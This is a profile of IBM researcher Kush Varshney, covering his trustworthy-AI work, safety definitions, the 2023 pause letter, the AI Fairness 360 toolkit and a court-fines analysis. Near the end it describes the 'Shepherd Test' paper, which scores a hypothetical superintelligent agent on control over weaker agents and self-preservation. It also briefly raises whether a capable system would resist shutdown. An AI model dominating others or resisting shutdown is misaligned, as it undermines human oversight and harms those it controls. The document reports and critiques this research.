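# Kush Varshney's talks and interviews on trustworthy AI

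## Who Kush Varshney is and where he has spoken

Kush R. Varshney (born 1982) is an electrical engineer and machine learning researcher at IBM Research. He studies what machine learning software, which learns patterns from data, needs besides accuracy before people can sensibly rely on it in fields such as lending, hiring and medicine. His free book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, came out in 2022, and he helped create AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently. He has presented his views in conference talks, in podcast interviews since 2018 and, since 2024, on a weekly panel show that IBM produces.

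### Career

In a 2021 interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Varshney called himself the son and grandson of electrical engineering professors and credited that privilege for his smooth path. He earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell in 2004 and a doctorate at MIT in 2010. He trained in signal processing, the mathematics of getting information out of noisy measurements, and wrote his master's thesis on radar images, according to his CV (Varshney, 2026). IBM hired him in 2010, made him a manager in 2016 and named him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank, in April 2024.

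Varshney became interested in trustworthy AI through his first projects at the company. On ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, he recalled joining a group under Saška Mojsilović that used machine learning to make predictions about people, which he had not imagined was possible. In one project, the group predicted which employees were likely to resign, so that managers could offer them a reason to stay. Other projects concerned health care. Varshney said that because such decisions matter a good deal to the people they affect, somebody has to be able to see why the model made its prediction, and the model must not systematically disadvantage some groups.

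His publication record supports this, at least for the first demand. By October 2013 he was lecturing on a way to learn readable rules from data, with workforce analytics as the application. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, Varshney (2022) explained to a mathematics workshop in Banff that the method borrows from the mass screening of army recruits. A laboratory mixes the blood of several recruits and tests the mixture. A positive result means at least one of them is ill, and with well-chosen mixtures a few tests can identify who.

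In the learning problem, each candidate condition (say, "this employee has a quota-based pay plan") takes the place of a recruit, and each past case takes the place of a mixture. The algorithm looks for a short list of conditions such that a case is positive when at least one of them holds. In symbols, yᵢ = OR over all j of (aᵢⱼ AND wⱼ), where yᵢ is the outcome of case i, aᵢⱼ is 1 if condition j holds in that case, and wⱼ is 1 if condition j belongs to the rule. Real data rarely allow a perfect match, so the algorithm finds a rule that fits closely and that a manager can read and disagree with.

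Varshney found fairness harder. He told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that much of the field draws on critical theory, the study of how power shapes social values, and that this theory is based largely on an experience of marginalization that he had not overtly had. Alongside his research, he volunteered with DataKind, which pairs data scientists with nonprofits, and he and Mojsilović then started a similar programme at IBM.

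### The book

Varshney began writing a book shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. He had about ten years of applied work behind him and thought practitioners lacked a guide to the concepts. In his view, much of trustworthy machine learning is not difficult for someone who starts out thinking in the right way. Manning, a publisher of technical books, announced the book as *Trust in Machine Learning*, but that edition never appeared. In December 2021 he told the IEEE interviewer that his publisher had cancelled the contract when two-thirds of the manuscript was written, and that he would publish it himself.

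On ACM ByteCast he gave a different reason for publishing independently. He wanted people all over the world to have the knowledge, and he saw no point in an $80 book. The two accounts are compatible, though the later one leaves out the cancellation. Losing the publisher explains why he published independently, but he chose to offer a free PDF and to price the paperback at about $6.85, which he described as the lowest price Amazon's printing costs would allow. In the first week, a student in Ivory Coast wrote to thank him. Paperback sales were close to a thousand by the time of the interview, and he did not track downloads.

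Each chapter of his book covers one use case, a fictionalized version of a project he had worked on, in areas such as financial services, health care or workforce management. He wrote for project managers and data scientists who "do not shy away from a little math". Asked on the podcast what readers should take away, he said they should consider the use case before the technique, asking what they are trying to do, why, and whether anybody should do it at all. He also urged them not to take shortcuts, because he thinks most of the trouble starts when people hurry past such questions.

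### Talks, podcasts and panels

Varshney gave a talk titled *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?* on 17 May 2018 at the Uehiro-Carnegie-Oxford Ethics Conference in New York, and the Carnegie Council has published the full text. He introduced himself as an electrical engineer, "not an ethicist, not a philosopher, not a lawyer", and closed by asking the audience to tell him whether he was missing the point. He gave his first podcast interview that October, on *Talking Machines*, about AI for good.

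Varshney appeared on TWIML, a machine learning podcast, in episode 401, the Model Explainability Forum, which is the only entry on TWIML's *Kush Varshney* page. He lists it among the panels in his CV, dated 11 August 2020, so it was a group discussion well before the book existed, not an interview about it. In December 2020 he was a guest on *Making Data Simple*, hosted by Al Martin, an IBM sales executive. He appeared on EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* on 30 April 2021.

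The book led to several invitations in 2022. He appeared on Artificial Intelligence and You on 10 January, on ZenML's *Trustworthy ML with Kush Varshney* (2022) on 14 April, and on MLOps Community's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) on 21 September. The last two programmes are for engineers who keep machine learning systems running in companies. All three appearances came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

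ACM released its ByteCast interview with Varshney in mid-September 2023, but it was recorded that spring. Varshney mentioned a conference workshop a couple of weeks away, and the host, Bruke Kifle, asked about the open letter for a six-month pause in AI development as a current event. Varshney's remarks on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard therefore describe the models of early 2023. He joked that everything he was predicting would already have happened by the release date. He appeared on the podcast *Humans of AI* in December 2023 to discuss fairness and "decolonial perspectives". In September 2025 he recorded *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* for the IEEE Signal Processing Society, interviewed by his twin brother, Lav Varshney.

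His lectures are far more numerous, and their titles show roughly how his interests have changed. In 2016 and 2017 he spoke "On Making Machine Learning Safe". From 2018 to 2021 his usual title was "Developing Trust in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for High-Stakes Applications". In 2022 he began speaking on "Trustworthy Machine Learning", to audiences that included the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. He was still speaking on it in April 2024 at Argonne National Laboratory, where he was to argue that accuracy is not enough, according to the seminar notice, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024). By that summer he had moved to "The Alignment Problem, Solutions, and Limits". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values people give them. In 2025 he gave keynotes on "Human Agency in the Face of AI Agency".

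Varshney has appeared most regularly on *Mixture of Experts*, IBM's weekly show on AI news. He was on the first episode, on 3 May 2024, and his CV listed eighteen episodes by 15 May 2026. At least two more followed, IBM's *OpenAI's always-on agents, 700+ math manuscripts & HackerRank's AI interviewer* (2026) on 9 October and IBM's *Anthropic goes public, ChatGPT gets a wallet & AI designs new drugs* (2026) on 20 November. A handful of panellists discuss the week's stories, a format that suits quick reactions better than sustained argument. IBM attaches a notice that the opinions are the participants' alone, but it also pays Varshney and produces the show, which is worth remembering when the panel discusses IBM's products or its competitors.

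These appearances differ a lot in how well they support claims about what Varshney thinks. Hosts' summaries are the weakest evidence. In one, EqualAI wrongly told listeners in 2021 that Varshney had "recently released" *Trust in Machine Learning*, a book that Manning later cancelled. Transcripts are much better, but quotations from those of *Mixture of Experts* are reliable only once someone has checked them against the recording. IBM warns that AI tools may have produced the transcripts of its 2026 episodes, and an automatic transcript of a panel can credit one speaker with another's sentence. The strongest evidence is the ByteCast interview and the Carnegie talk, together with his slides and published writing.

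### Four attributes of trustworthiness

Varshney told Kifle that responsible AI covers AI ethics, trustworthy AI and AI governance. Ethics sets out what people should do, through principles, laws and norms. Trustworthy AI provides the theories, methods and tools to put those principles into effect, and governance makes the tools part of an organization's routine. For example, a bank's board might decide that its lending model must not disadvantage women (ethics), its engineers might find a way to measure and reduce the disadvantage (trustworthy AI), and a review committee might refuse to release any model that hasn't been tested for it (governance). Varshney's own work is building tools, but he told Kifle that tools without people and processes are "sitting on an island".

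Varshney explains what makes a system trustworthy by first asking what you would look for in a carpenter to work on your house. He takes four attributes from management research and finds a technical counterpart for each.

| Attribute | In the carpenter | In a machine learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can do the job | Accurate predictions |
| Reliability | Does it well in varied conditions | Robustness to changed data and to attack; fairness |
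| Two-way communication | Understands you, and you understand them | Explanations, stated uncertainty, open documentation; value alignment |
| Selflessness | Works for goals beyond their own | Use for social good; tools that empower everyone |

"Changed data" refers to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Varshney gives the example of the pandemic, when a model trained on people's behaviour in 2019 might do badly in 2020 because the world had changed. Fairness comes under reliability because he understands it as a system working about equally well for different people and groups, much as a reliable carpenter does sound work in every house. Communication includes both the explanations and confidence levels the system gives the user and the instructions society gives the system about what it wants. He calls the latter value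 alignment.

Varshney took a while to arrive at this way of explaining the scheme to an audience. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Varshney (2020) asked whether a decision is accurate, fair, easy to understand, transparent and accountable, and whether anyone tampered with it. None of these questions concerns the system's purpose. A year later, in *Trustworthy AI*, Varshney (2021) presented the four attributes, but without the carpenter example. He asked whether the audience trusted the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge to run fast, and illustrated reliability by showing fifteen of Kipchoge's races, thirteen of them wins. The example illustrates reliability but not selflessness, because Kipchoge's record is enough reason to trust him to run fast. The carpenter is a better example because a homeowner cannot inspect every joint and has to count on the carpenter's good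 intentions.

Varshney said on the podcast that the human attributes "exactly map" to what people want from machines, but the table in his 2022 slides suggests a looser fit for the fourth attribute, good intentions. The writers on human trust whom he cites there use phrases such as "concerned" and "low self-orientation", which describe a person's motives. His technical entry in the same column reads "social good; empowering", which describes what somebody does with a system and who gets to use it. If a credit union and a predatory lender ran the same model on the same applicants, its accuracy, robustness and explanations would be identical. Only the fourth attribute would differ, entirely because of the owners.

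A more general difficulty is that trusting a person differs from relying on a thing. A carpenter who cuts corners has let the homeowner down and can answer for it, which isn't true of a ladder that breaks, although its manufacturer may have let the owner down. A lending model is like the ladder in this respect, however well it scores on the first three attributes. Varshney seems half aware of the problem, since he said that a system that reports its own uncertainty is humble only "in a sense".

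The analogy works better if the thing to be trusted is the system together with the organization behind it. One entry in his table, which he takes from Sucher and Gupta, already fits this reading. The wording is serving others' interests "as well as its own", and "its" fits a company better than a carpenter. On this reading, the first three attributes help a customer decide whether to rely on the machine, and the fourth is a judgement about the people who built and run it. The list is useful and gives engineers something to test, but it does not establish that a machine with all four attributes deserves trust in the way a person does.

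A lending model only returns a score, but a newer system, such as a language model carrying out a long task for someone, can serve that person's interests or work against them along the way. Engineers can therefore observe something close to selflessness in the system's own behaviour. Varshney's scheme places this under value alignment, which is part of communication. He has also continued to write about trust itself, in "Humble AI" (2023) and "When Trust is Zero Sum" (2025), with Jason D'Cruz among his co-authors.

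## What he means by safety and which harms he puts first

In his 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk of harm and epistemic uncertainty about it. He counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. He argued that machine learning, as engineers usually practise it, reduces only risk, so a model can be as good as the standard method allows and still be unsafe.

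In 2023 and 2024, interviewers asked him about pausing AI development and about machines more capable than people. He said that harms people already suffer should come first. His definition of safety makes that priority harder to defend than he seems to think.

### Where the definition comes from

Varshney has said that he first heard about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in December 2015, at a symposium where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was speaking. The symposium was part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. People used the word "safety" all day without defining it, so he went home and tried to work out what it meant to him. The story comes from an episode of *Mixture of Experts*, as transcribed by machine in Learning Library's *Synthetic Data, AI Agents, Safety*. The transcript doesn't label speakers, but the host puts the question to Kush by name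 and the dates fit. A month after the symposium, he set out his definition in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) and thanked the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for asking what he meant by "safety".

He took the definition from Niklas Möller, a philosopher of risk, and applied it to machine learning, which had no safety rules of its own. Road engineers limit how sharply a road may curve and toy makers avoid lead paint, but neither rule helps someone building a loan model. Later that year, he and Homa Alemzadeh, who had studied accidents in robotic surgery, extended the idea to surgical robots and self-driving cars in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016).

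Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds a threshold, so safety doesn't cover every mistake, such as a bad film recommendation. Society decides where the threshold lies, but not consistently. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that people accept hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. Above the threshold, the aim is to reduce "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms".

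### What an average leaves out

Machine learning has its own technical meaning of "risk", the average loss a model would incur over all the cases it could meet:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here h is the model, x is what it knows about a case, y is the correct answer, L measures how bad a wrong answer is, and f describes how likely each combination of x and y is. Nobody has f. Engineers have m past cases, so they minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on those:

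R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With enough cases from the same source, the second quantity approaches the first. Varshney objects that safety problems tend to arise where this reasoning fails. Future cases may follow a different distribution from past ones, and the difference may be unknown. Some kinds of people may hardly appear in the data, so the model has to extrapolate to them from other people. And a model that is excellent on average may be used on only a few patients, who may be the ones it handles badly.

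The loss function can also be misleading, because it usually measures how far a prediction is from the truth, regardless of how much harm the error does to people. A typical spam filter treats losing an urgent message from your boss as no worse than losing a trivial one. So standard practice reduces risk in Varshney's sense only if somebody has first built that harm into the loss function.

In an invented example, a model recommends treatments, and each harmful error counts as 100 units of harm. For 95% of patients, it errs in 2% of cases. The other 5% have a rare combination of illnesses, and their error rate, p, is known only to be between 2% and 40%. The large group contributes 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 to the expected harm per patient, and the small group contributes 0.05 × p × 100, or 5p. The total is therefore between 2.0 and 3.9, and more data on the large group will not narrow that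 range. The average also hides who is in danger, since the expected harm to a patient in the small group could be anywhere from 2 to 40.

### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney took four ways of making things safer from Möller and Sven Ove Hansson's survey of engineering practice and found a use for each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with helium because hydrogen burns. In a model, the hazard is a pattern that holds only in the training data. Varshney's remedy is a model that people can read, or one that relies only on causes of the outcome. IBM's project on predicting resignations shows why. Some employees had joined when IBM bought their companies, under contracts that required them to stay for a fixed time. The contract terms predicted resignations in past data but would not continue to do so.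 Varshney and Alemzadeh report that the team found this because it had insisted on readable rules. They add that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. An inherently safe model may be less accurate on the usual tests.

A safe-fail system does no damage when it can't do its job. A train with a dead man's switch stops when the driver lets go, and a model can decline to predict and hand the case to a person. Knowing when the model should do this is hard. Engineers usually treat a model as unsure near its decision boundary, the line separating "yes" cases from "no" cases. But where data are sparse, the line is itself a guess, so distance from it is a poor measure of certainty. The resignation project had such a case, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else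 in the records. Varshney would always send such a case to a person. This works only if the person has time to decide, and a machine that acts within milliseconds can at best stop.

Safety reserves are the machine learning counterpart of building a boiler wall thicker than it needs to be. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model if somebody knew θ. The engineer then picks the model h with the smallest value of

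max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

This is the furthest the model could fall short of the best choice. In the invented example, suppose a second, simpler model errs in 2.8% of cases for everybody, so its loss is 2.8. The original model is better by 0.8 if p is 2%, but the simpler model is better by 1.1 if p is 40%. The rule selects the simpler model because its worst shortfall is smaller. Varshney also counts fairness as a safety reserve, since it can limit how much more harm one group bears than another.

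Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney suggests designing software to steer inexperienced users away from mistakes in choosing data and tests, and opening code and data to outside inspection. He thinks open data matters more, because a model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code. Open data is also hardest to provide where the stakes are highest, as in medicine and lending, because the records are private. His first paper on the subject lists disclosing personal data as a safety issue.

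### The Bayesian objection

Varshney raised an objection to his own scheme in the talk. A Bayesian, who expresses every kind of ignorance as a probability, would see no difference between risk and epistemic uncertainty. In the example, a Bayesian would judge how plausible each value of p is and take the average. If that average is 10%, the original model has an expected cost of 2.4, which is lower than the simpler model's. If it is 30%, the original model's expected cost rises to 3.4 and the simpler model is better. The two models are equal at 18%.

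He asked the audience to treat the two as different for the purposes of the talk, and his papers also keep the distinction without much argument. The distinction needs defending, because Bayesians can explain most of what he wants without it. They can even calculate how much it would be worth to study the small group before choosing a model. The best defence is probably the practical one that keeping uncertainty separate makes it harder to present a guess as a measurement. Nobody in the example has evidence on whether p is above or below 18%, yet a cost of 2.4 looks just as solid in a report as one based on ten thousand patients.

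But the range used in the worst-case rule is also a guess. If the experts had put the upper limit at 25% instead of 40%, the original model's worst shortfall would drop to 0.35 and the rule would select that model. Varshney's definition includes harms that nobody has thought of, but his formula cannot include them because they have no range.

### Which applications count

Varshney's first paper divided applications into Type A, where safety matters, and Type B, where it mostly doesn't. By the time of the talk, he divided them into three classes.

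In the decision sciences, models support important decisions about people, such as diagnoses, loans and prison sentences. Errors do serious harm, predictions are few, and the training data may not represent the people concerned. Cyber-physical systems are machines such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and autonomous weapons. They can get into so many situations that nobody can list the outcomes, let alone estimate the harm from each. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose simulating rare failures and using 14 years of accident reports held by the US Food and Drug Administration to estimate how harmful outcomes are.

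Data products are automated information services, such as a web portal that chooses which news story to show. Varshney told the Carnegie audience that these do not raise safety issues. He said that mistakes affect only the quality of the service, and that companies have so much data that little epistemic uncertainty remains. He and Alemzadeh had considered the objection that someone who sees adverts only for lower-paid jobs may end up with a worse life, but they rejected it because the consequence was delayed and "only hypothetical".

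This is the weakest part of the argument. The definition covers sets of events as well as single ones, so a portal that shows a false medical story to ten million readers may cause serious harm even if each showing does almost no harm. Delay is also a poor test, because much of the damage from a refused loan comes later too. A company with data on a billion clicks knows a lot about clicking but may still be very uncertain about how its choices affect readers, because clicks don't measure those effects.

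Varshney has a reason to draw a line somewhere, because if every remote consequence counted, the threshold would exclude nothing and engineers could not set priorities. But the line should depend on the total harm a system could cause, regardless of the type of product. His later remarks are consistent with this. A chatbot is an information service, and by 2023 he was listing bullying by chatbots and incitement to violence among the harms that most needed attention.

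### The pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. It argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit, and it wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. Other AI research could continue, but the institute wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

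On ACM ByteCast, Kifle described the letter to Varshney more loosely, as a six-month pause on developing AI systems. Varshney replied by comparing AI to aviation. He said that from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the Boeing 707 in 1958, the aim was just to get aeroplanes to work. Their basic design has hardly changed since, and attention has moved to safety, efficiency and automation. He put the fatality rate per mile at 300 or 400 times lower than in the 1970s. He said AI was finishing its own first fifty years, perhaps with the success of deep learning in 2012 or the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the focus now had to be on safety.

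He did not think a "complete moratorium" would help, because safety research and the rest of AI research advance together. He wanted more regulation, which for him included social norms and market pressure as well as law. He also said it was good that people used the letter to point out risks.

The analogy supports the shift to safety better than it supports his doubts about a pause. Authorities grounded the de Havilland Comet in 1954 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after fatal crashes, while airlines kept flying other aircraft. The letter's request was closer to these groundings than to a complete moratorium. Aircraft designers could also concentrate on safety because the design had settled, whereas the letter's complaint was that AI systems were changing faster than anyone could study them. Varshney makes a fair point that safety research needs capable systems to work on, but laboratories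 would still have had GPT-4 during the pause.

Market pressure is also likely to be weaker than in aviation. Passengers can refuse to fly with an airline whose planes crash, but someone wrongly denied a loan because of a lending model is not the model's customer and may never learn what happened. This is a reason to rely more on law than the aviation analogy suggests.

### Present harms and superintelligence

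Varshney told Kifle that attention should go to problems people encounter every day, such as systems that bully them, share things out unequally or work in ways nobody can see. He contrasted this focus with a long-term view focused on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

Others have also argued for this order. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. An essay in Noema argues that working on present problems also gives researchers chances to reduce existential risk. But the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who has worked on both AI ethics and AI safety, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between them is a false one. The disagreement is partly about how much the work overlaps. Better methods for detecting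 when a model faces a case it can't handle would help with both kinds of harm, but a test for bias in lending doesn't show whether a more capable system would resist being switched off.

Varshney returned to the subject on 21 June 2024, in the eighth episode of *Mixture of Experts*. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had just founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose only goal was superintelligence. According to the transcript, Varshney saw it as another case of idealism meeting reality, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Such work needs enormous investment, and investors want a return. He expected somebody to be "at the table, asking to be fed" in two or three years. He also thought that scaling conflicts with caring, so nobody can fully do both. If so, the problem also applies to IBM, which has shareholders too.

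When asked whether he believed in the mission, Varshney cited the seventh generation principle of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Native American nations. He took it to mean thinking 150 or 200 years ahead, and found it a little pretentious to worry about a hundred generations. He agreed that superintelligence carries risks but preferred to protect things now.

That reply does not address the concern in the pause letter, which was about systems that laboratories might build within years. It also does not follow easily from his definition of safety, although he said on the show that the definition lends itself to present harms. The definition includes reducing the probability of expected harms, which does favor a focus on present ones. But it also includes reducing the possibility of unexpected harms, and that covers very severe outcomes with no known probability, of which human extinction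 is the extreme case.

Varshney could also defend working on present systems first with two arguments he did not make in either interview. In his papers, epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people could in principle remedy. Doctors can reduce it by learning how a model treats patients with rare illnesses, but research on a machine that doesn't exist may teach very little. Second, if any imaginable catastrophe could be included in the worst-case formula, it would outweigh everything else and make the formula useless. These are serious reasons, but they weaken as AI systems become more capable, because researchers then have something to test.

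His most direct recent work on the subject, *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025), proposes such a test, called the Shepherd Test. It examines how a very capable AI would treat weaker agents, a relationship the paper compares with the way humans care for animals, control them and eat them. In one scenario, a household robot earns rewards only for how well the home runs. It shares the home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that needs charging. Researchers would watch whether it helps the others, uses them or shuts them down, and how it justifies its choice.

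The paper is unclear about whether passing its test is desirable. Its abstract calls the ability to nurture, manipulate and use weaker agents a "potentially dangerous" threshold, but elsewhere the paper says an AI that passes will recognise the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. The formal version scores an agent from 0 to 1 on its use of others, control over them, care for them and self-preservation. To pass, an agent needs high scores for use, control and self-preservation, but only a moderate score for care. Ethical justification, which the prose calls crucial, isn't scored, so an agent could pass by dominating others and preserving itself, with moderate care for them and no moral reasoning.

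Even so, the proposal fits Varshney's definition of safety better than his remarks on superintelligence do. It treats a powerful agent's behaviour as an unknown that researchers can investigate in simulation, much as he and Alemzadeh had proposed for surgical robots. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe and does not rank it against present harms. No other statement by Varshney on catastrophic risk from 2025 or 2026 was found, but he spoke often in those years, including in lectures on human agency, and may have discussed it in those talks.

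## Fairness toolkits and social good projects

Varshney's best-known work on present harms is AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit he and 17 colleagues at IBM released in 2018. It measures differences between groups and offers ways to reduce them. But in interviews he calls such tools only a starting point. Most of what he says about fairness in practice concerns decisions people make before anyone runs the software.

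### How AI Fairness 360 works

The engineer first tells the toolkit which outcome is the good one (getting a loan, say), which attribute to protect, such as race or gender, and which group has historically had the advantage. The simplest metrics then compare how often each group gets the good outcome. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The disparate impact ratio is

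(30/100) ÷ (60/100) = 0.5

A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. This lender's ratio is well below 0.8, a common threshold taken from a rule of thumb that US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring.

The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 48 people in group A. It could also leave group A at 30 and cut group B to 37, which would help nobody. The ratio also doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. If 30 people in group A and 60 in group B would have repaid, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would still score 0.5. Another metric in the toolkit, equal opportunity difference, compares approval rates only among the people who would have repaid. For that model, the difference would be zero. Neither metric shows why fewer people in group A could repay, which may be the result of past discrimination.

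*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit's first release, which had more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms. The paper does not name a best metric. The right one depends on the context, and no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the user has to choose.

The algorithms work at three points. Some change the data before training. One of these, reweighing, gives each past case a weight so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome:

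weight = (share of cases in the group × share with the outcome) ÷ share with both

If the lender's figures are past decisions, the engineer can weight them and then train the model as usual. Half the applicants are in group A, 45% of all applicants got a loan, and 15% were both in group A and approved. Each approved applicant in group A therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 ÷ 0.15 = 1.5, and each approved applicant in group B gets 0.75. Both groups then have the equivalent of 45 approvals.

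Other algorithms act during training, for example by adding a penalty for unequal results to the loss that the model minimises. A third set changes some of the finished model's predictions, often the close calls. These are the easiest to install because they need no retraining, so a company can apply them even to a model it bought from someone else. In US lending, however, deciding individual cases by an applicant's race or sex is illegal, so these corrections may be the hardest to defend.

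IBM followed with AI Explainability 360, which collects methods for explaining a model's predictions, and later gave the fairness toolkit to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Bellamy and colleagues list seven packages that came before AI Fairness 360, two of which also corrected bias. They claim that AI Fairness 360 was the first to combine metrics, corrections, explanations of the metrics and a design suited to industry. Varshney therefore overstated its novelty when he told Kifle on ACM ByteCast that nothing like it existed in 2018.

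### Before anyone runs the software

Varshney thinks many people are good at meeting requirements and that setting them is the hard part. Teams set requirements during problem specification, when they settle the questions of purpose that his book puts first and decide how to measure success. He wants people with varied backgrounds involved at this stage because they notice different harms, especially if they have been oppressed.

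The lending example supports him. Choosing between the two metrics means deciding what the lender owes its applicants, and the toolkit can't make that decision. Somebody from a neighbourhood that banks have long avoided might also ask why so few people there apply, a problem that no metric calculated on applicants alone would reveal.

Research on practitioners broadly agrees with Varshney. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes ready-made metrics and correction algorithms as the toolkits' main functions. Its interviews and survey suggest that practitioners also need help fitting the metrics to their own situation and discussing them with colleagues. The study proposes changes to the design of the toolkits, whereas Varshney puts more weight on the organizations that use them. He suggested an ethics board or a bottom-up effort by staff,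 but didn't say who should have the power to stop a project. If a diverse panel lacks that power, the company can go ahead even after the panel points out a harm.

His warning against shortcuts applies to the later stages too. In Humans of AI's December 2023 podcast interview, *Pioneering AI Fairness and Decolonial Perspectives with Kush Varshney*, he said that data preparation, modelling and evaluation each need their own checks, and that a failed check should trigger a warning or stop the process. He also said that foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks, change the order of work. Developers gather the data and train the model first, and a team decides what to use it for afterwards. A bank that builds a lending assistant on such a model can specify its own problem carefully and still inherit data choices it had no part in. Varshney said that evaluation then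 becomes more like auditing, because nobody can test everything the model might do.

He also told Kifle that the existing toolkits still work when a language model makes a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, but conceded that they don't address the new risks of generated text, such as invented facts or abuse. Disparate impact, for example, is calculated by counting good outcomes, and a paragraph of advice usually has no single outcome to count.

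### Court fines in Jefferson County

Varshney's projects with nonprofits are a better test of his views on problem specification, because the people with the problem come from outside the laboratory. After volunteering with DataKind, he and Mojsilović started IBM Science for Social Good in about 2015. He told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that it had completed more than 35 projects by December 2021. The total was close to 40 two years later, so most came before ChatGPT. He traced his interest in such work partly to a great-grandfather who studied glassmaking at MIT in 1905, then opened a school and a factory in India to show that the country could sustain its own industry.

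Asked for an example on the podcast, Varshney chose an analysis of court fines and fees in Jefferson County, Alabama, which includes Birmingham. IBM worked on it with Alabama Appleseed, an advocacy group, and the organization now called the Center for Justice Innovation. The county's judges supported the work and helped the team get the data. Lara Yejas, Joshi and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Racial and Neighborhood Disparities in Legal Financial Obligations in Jefferson County, Alabama*, with Varshney as the last author.

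They had about 27,000 cases from 2014 to 2019 and wanted to know which people owed unusually large amounts for the same charge. They described each person by race, age, gender and four features of the neighbourhood, such as income. Six of these features have two values, so a group can include either value or both, giving three options. Age has three bands, and a group can include one, two or all three, giving seven options. That makes 3⁶ × 7 = 5,103 possible groups, too many to compare by hand for every charge.

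The team used multidimensional subset scanning, a method Varshney learned from colleagues at IBM's Africa laboratory. For each charge, the algorithm searches for a group and a dollar threshold where far more of the group's members than expected owe above the threshold. It changes one feature at a time and stops when no single change makes the group stand out more.

The largest disparity was in first-degree marijuana possession, a felony. Black men aged 30 to 54 made up 41% of the 194 people charged but 85% of those who owed more than $2,337. Lara Yejas and colleagues describe them as 9.8 times more likely to do so, but 9.8 is a ratio of odds. Their percentages imply that these men were about eight times as likely to owe that much. Even that may overstate the gap, since the algorithm chose both the group and the threshold to maximize the contrast in such a small sample. The analysis also doesn't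 adjust for previous convictions, and only about 13,000 of the cases had complete information. Homeless people, some of the poorest defendants, are missing because they had no address to match to a neighbourhood.

The result for bad cheques surprised the team. Middle-aged men in affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods were 4.67 times more likely to owe more than $803, though they were only 5% of the 800 people charged. Lara Yejas and colleagues suggest that these men owed more because they wrote larger cheques. They present the finding as evidence that the method can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for.

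Later work in the county suggests that bad cheques are a different kind of problem. Picard and Nelson report in *Crime and Garnishment* that the average person charged is a Black woman in her forties, and that a $100 cheque typically turns into a debt of just under $770. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Findings from the Jefferson County Equitable Fines and Fees Project* adds that 85% of the cheques were for groceries. The IBM algorithm looked for debts that were large in dollars. It might have picked out these women instead if it had looked for debts that were large relative to the cheque. This supports Varshney's view of problem specification better than anything he said about the project, because the team decided what counted as a high debt before the search began.

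The judges saw the results in 2022, and the project received funding for further research. On the podcast, Varshney said that the county was starting a pilot in which the court would charge $100 for everything, and a defendant who paid immediately would be finished. He is the only source for the $100 figure. Lara Yejas and colleagues, writing later, only expected the court to test some remedies over the next few years. Davis Vanguard's *Jefferson County's Fines and Fees System Ineffective, Report Finds* (2025) confirms that a pilot to reduce debt has begun, but gives no amount or results.

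Some evidence suggests that a low flat fee could work. PARCA's *Lower Fines and Fees Raise MORE Revenue than Higher Fines and Fees* (2025) summarizes a study by MDRC, a social policy research organization, that covered five years of cases. The quarter of people with the smallest debts (median $121) tended to pay them off. For the quarter with the largest debts (median $1,827), the amount owed nearly doubled in five years, partly because the court adds 30% when someone is 90 days late. Overall, 42% of people paid nothing.

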